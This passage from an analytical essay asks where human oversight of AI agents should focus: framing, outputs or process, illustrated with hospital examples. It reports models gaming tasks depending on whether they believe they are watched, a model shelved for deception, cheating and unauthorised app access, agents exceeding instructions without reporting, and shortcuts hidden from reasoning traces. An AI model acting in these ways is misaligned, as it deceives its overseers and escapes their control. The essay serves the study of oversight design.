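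This can reasonably be called a framing error by Google's developers, since they chose the scoring method and it is part of the test of success. But that doesn't help a person who later asks such a model to fix a bug, because their brief contains nothing to correct. The model also doesn't seem simply to misunderstand what people want. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader is. A model that had only misread its instructions would have no reason to act differently when it thought nobody was checking.

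OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a second example. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. These brief news accounts don't give the tasks or how often the model misbehaved. They do show that oversight worked through behavioral testing, which exposed a problem that a more careful reading of the instructions would not have, and through the decision not to release the model.

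Such behaviour also reduces the value of a good frame, because correcting a brief achieves nothing if the system then ignores it. If this happens in 30 per cent of projects, the hour spent on the frame in the invented example is worth 70 per cent of 2.7, or 1.9, and the output is again the best place to spend it. Checking the process by reading the model's reasoning also becomes less useful. In the Google run, a perfect reader who relied on the reasoning alone could have found 89 per cent of the shortcuts at the start but only 64 per cent at the end. Tests of what the system did don't rely on its stated reasoning.

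### Frames that change after approval

A system can also depart from an approved frame without intending to deceive. Human designers normally revise a problem as they work on its solution, a process called co-evolution, and an agent that works for weeks has many chances to reinterpret its instructions. If the chance of a significant change were 3 per cent each working day, which is a guess, the chance of at least one over 20 days would be 46 per cent. The frame approved on the first day would then last to the end in only slightly more than half of such projects.

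The agent could prevent some of this by stopping to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured when an answer still helps. They gave AI agents 84 task descriptions from which earlier researchers had removed something important, then supplied the missing information at set points during the work. The agents could not ask for it themselves. For tasks that involve using several software tools, the table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent didn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which file or data source to use.

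| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early recovered almost the whole loss. By 30 per cent of the way through, three quarters of the benefit had gone, and by 70 per cent all of it had. This is the most direct experimental support for settling the frame first. However, the tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10 per cent of the way through" means the first or second action. The results don't establish that a correction on the third day of a month-long project would come too late, especially if the agent has time to start again.

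Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but their figures hardly support this. Agents given this information 30 or 50 per cent of the way through gained 3 points out of a possible 24, and each kind of missing information was tested on at most 28 combinations of task and model. A late correction can be well worth making, although they state in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On programming tasks where a rule or limit was missing, agents that learned of it 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those that never did.

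When the agents chose for themselves whether and when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. In 300 further sessions where they could question a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better, but the complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that greater ability doesn't guarantee it.

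When agents do ask for missing information, it helps. In *LHAW*, the source of Gulati and colleagues' tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise always complete within three attempts. Its success rate fell to 60.5 per cent, and rose to 73.7 when it could ask questions. With two pieces missing, it fell to 38.7 per cent but recovered to 80.6. The two sets of tasks differed, but the better recovery may be because a large gap is easier to notice. Pu and colleagues similarly found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting it could make them realise that something was missing.

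Questions also take up people's time, hold up the work and, if there are too many, make users lose trust in the agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes one way to limit them, in which an agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that a hospital wants fewer missed appointments or more patients seen. A question that settles this provides 1 bit of information. If the agent is already 99 per cent sure that the hospital wants fewer missed appointments, the same question is expected to provide only 0.08 bits, so the agent will probably not ask it. The method therefore resolves only doubts that the agent already has, and it fails when the agent is confident in the wrong frame.

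These experiments are also hard to apply to a hospital because the simulated users always knew the missing information. A manager who wrongly believes that patients miss appointments because they forget will answer the agent's question quickly and confidently, and the agent will carry on with a bad frame that now has human approval.

A hospital could require the agent to stop before it drops a requirement, adds a limit or changes how it measures success. An agent that exceeds its instructions may not report such changes, so someone should also compare the current task with the approved version at fixed intervals. Another AI system could do most of the comparing and show that person only the differences, which would keep *h* small.

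### Why reviewers stop paying attention

So far, *g* has been fixed, but people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when an automated system missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt. The pilots had the information they needed to notice.

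Part of the reason is economic. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI makes fewer mistakes, an organisation has to pay more to keep people looking for them. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a reviewer receives a bonus *B* whenever the final work is correct, and careful checking takes effort that the reviewer values at *c*. Checking changes the result only if the AI has made an error (probability *p*) and the reviewer catches it (probability *g*), so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if

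*B* ≥ *c* / (*pg*)

If careful review takes effort worth 10 pounds to the reviewer and catches half the errors, the bonus for correct work has to be at least 100 pounds when the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, 1,000 pounds at 2 per cent, and 10,000 pounds at 0.2 per cent. The organisation would also pay it in nearly every case, since the work is nearly always correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as AI improves.

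That condition matters because many people check things carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame. Wharton's summary warns against relying on professional norms alone, but the model doesn't show that they fail. Better incentives can help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but increased mental effort, so people completed fewer tasks. Some people also began to distrust the AI's advice when it was clearly better than their own judgement.

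Lack of practice may make matters worse. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workplace where people learn from the cases they work through themselves when the AI would have failed, and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share of cases equal to

*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn and *γ* is how fast they forget. If they learn and forget at the same rate, the share is 91 per cent when the AI fails a tenth of the time and 99 per cent when it fails a hundredth of the time. The paper reaches a similar figure for radiologists, who would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI.

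This would remove most of the reason for using AI, but it assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. The paper notes that the paradox remains unless checking a correct answer teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. But it becomes very mild. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much, the two shares become 65 and 66 per cent, and better AI hardly changes how much practice people need.

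Reviewing frames is less monotonous than checking outputs. A hospital might start two AI projects a month but send out 500 AI-written letters a week. However, an organisation can pay a bonus for accuracy only if it eventually learns whether the work was right, and it seldom learns that about a frame. The hospital could instead plant known faults in some project briefs and reward whoever finds them. If a tenth of the briefs contain a planted fault, a bonus of about 200 pounds is enough in the example above, however good the AI becomes. But reviewers may get good at finding only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

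Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that organisations benefit when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. This could favour spending attention on the frame. Suppose a new system makes half as many errors in its output, and its reviewers become complacent and catch 25 per cent of them instead of 50. The value of an hour spent checking the output falls from 2.0 to 0.5, while an hour spent checking the frame is worth 0.9 even if people catch only a tenth of bad frames. But this assumes the new system is no better at framing than the old one, and newer models have already become much better at translating mathematical problems faithfully.

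### Which tasks to start with the frame

Human attention should usually go to the framing first when a task is new, its goal is loosely stated and its results are hard to reverse, as with a hospital's booking policy or a team's year-long research programme. Framing errors are fairly likely in such work, and the tests people write for it tend to share the brief's assumptions. The reviewer must also be able to add something, such as a fact about the hospital that nobody has written down. Otherwise, the hospital might do better to spend that time on a small trial.

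Formal mathematics also belongs here, although the problem is well defined and people have little to teach the system about solving it. A proof checker catches faulty steps, so *m* is close to zero for the output, and a person only has to check the translation into a formal statement.

In routine work, checking the output is a better use of time than re-examining the frame. If a hospital has used the same instructions for thousands of appointment letters, patients and staff have probably exposed most of the faults in the instructions, so an hour is better spent reading a random sample of the letters. The frame needs another look when circumstances change, such as when the clinic moves. The output should also come first when an attempt costs little and does no harm. A manager who wants a chart can ask for one, see that it answers the wrong question and ask again in less time than it would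 take to write a careful brief.

When an agent can spend money, change medical records or send messages on a hospital's behalf, how it carries out a task deserves human attention ahead of the brief or the output. One unauthorised action can do serious damage even when the brief is good, and may do it before there is any output to inspect. The hospital can restrict what the agent is able to do and require approval for actions that it can't undo. Setting these limits once may protect hundreds of later tasks, so the setup takes very little time per task.

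This ranking does not apply where people have a right to decide the goal themselves. For example, if residents have a right to decide what a road is for, the city should ask them before an AI system starts planning.
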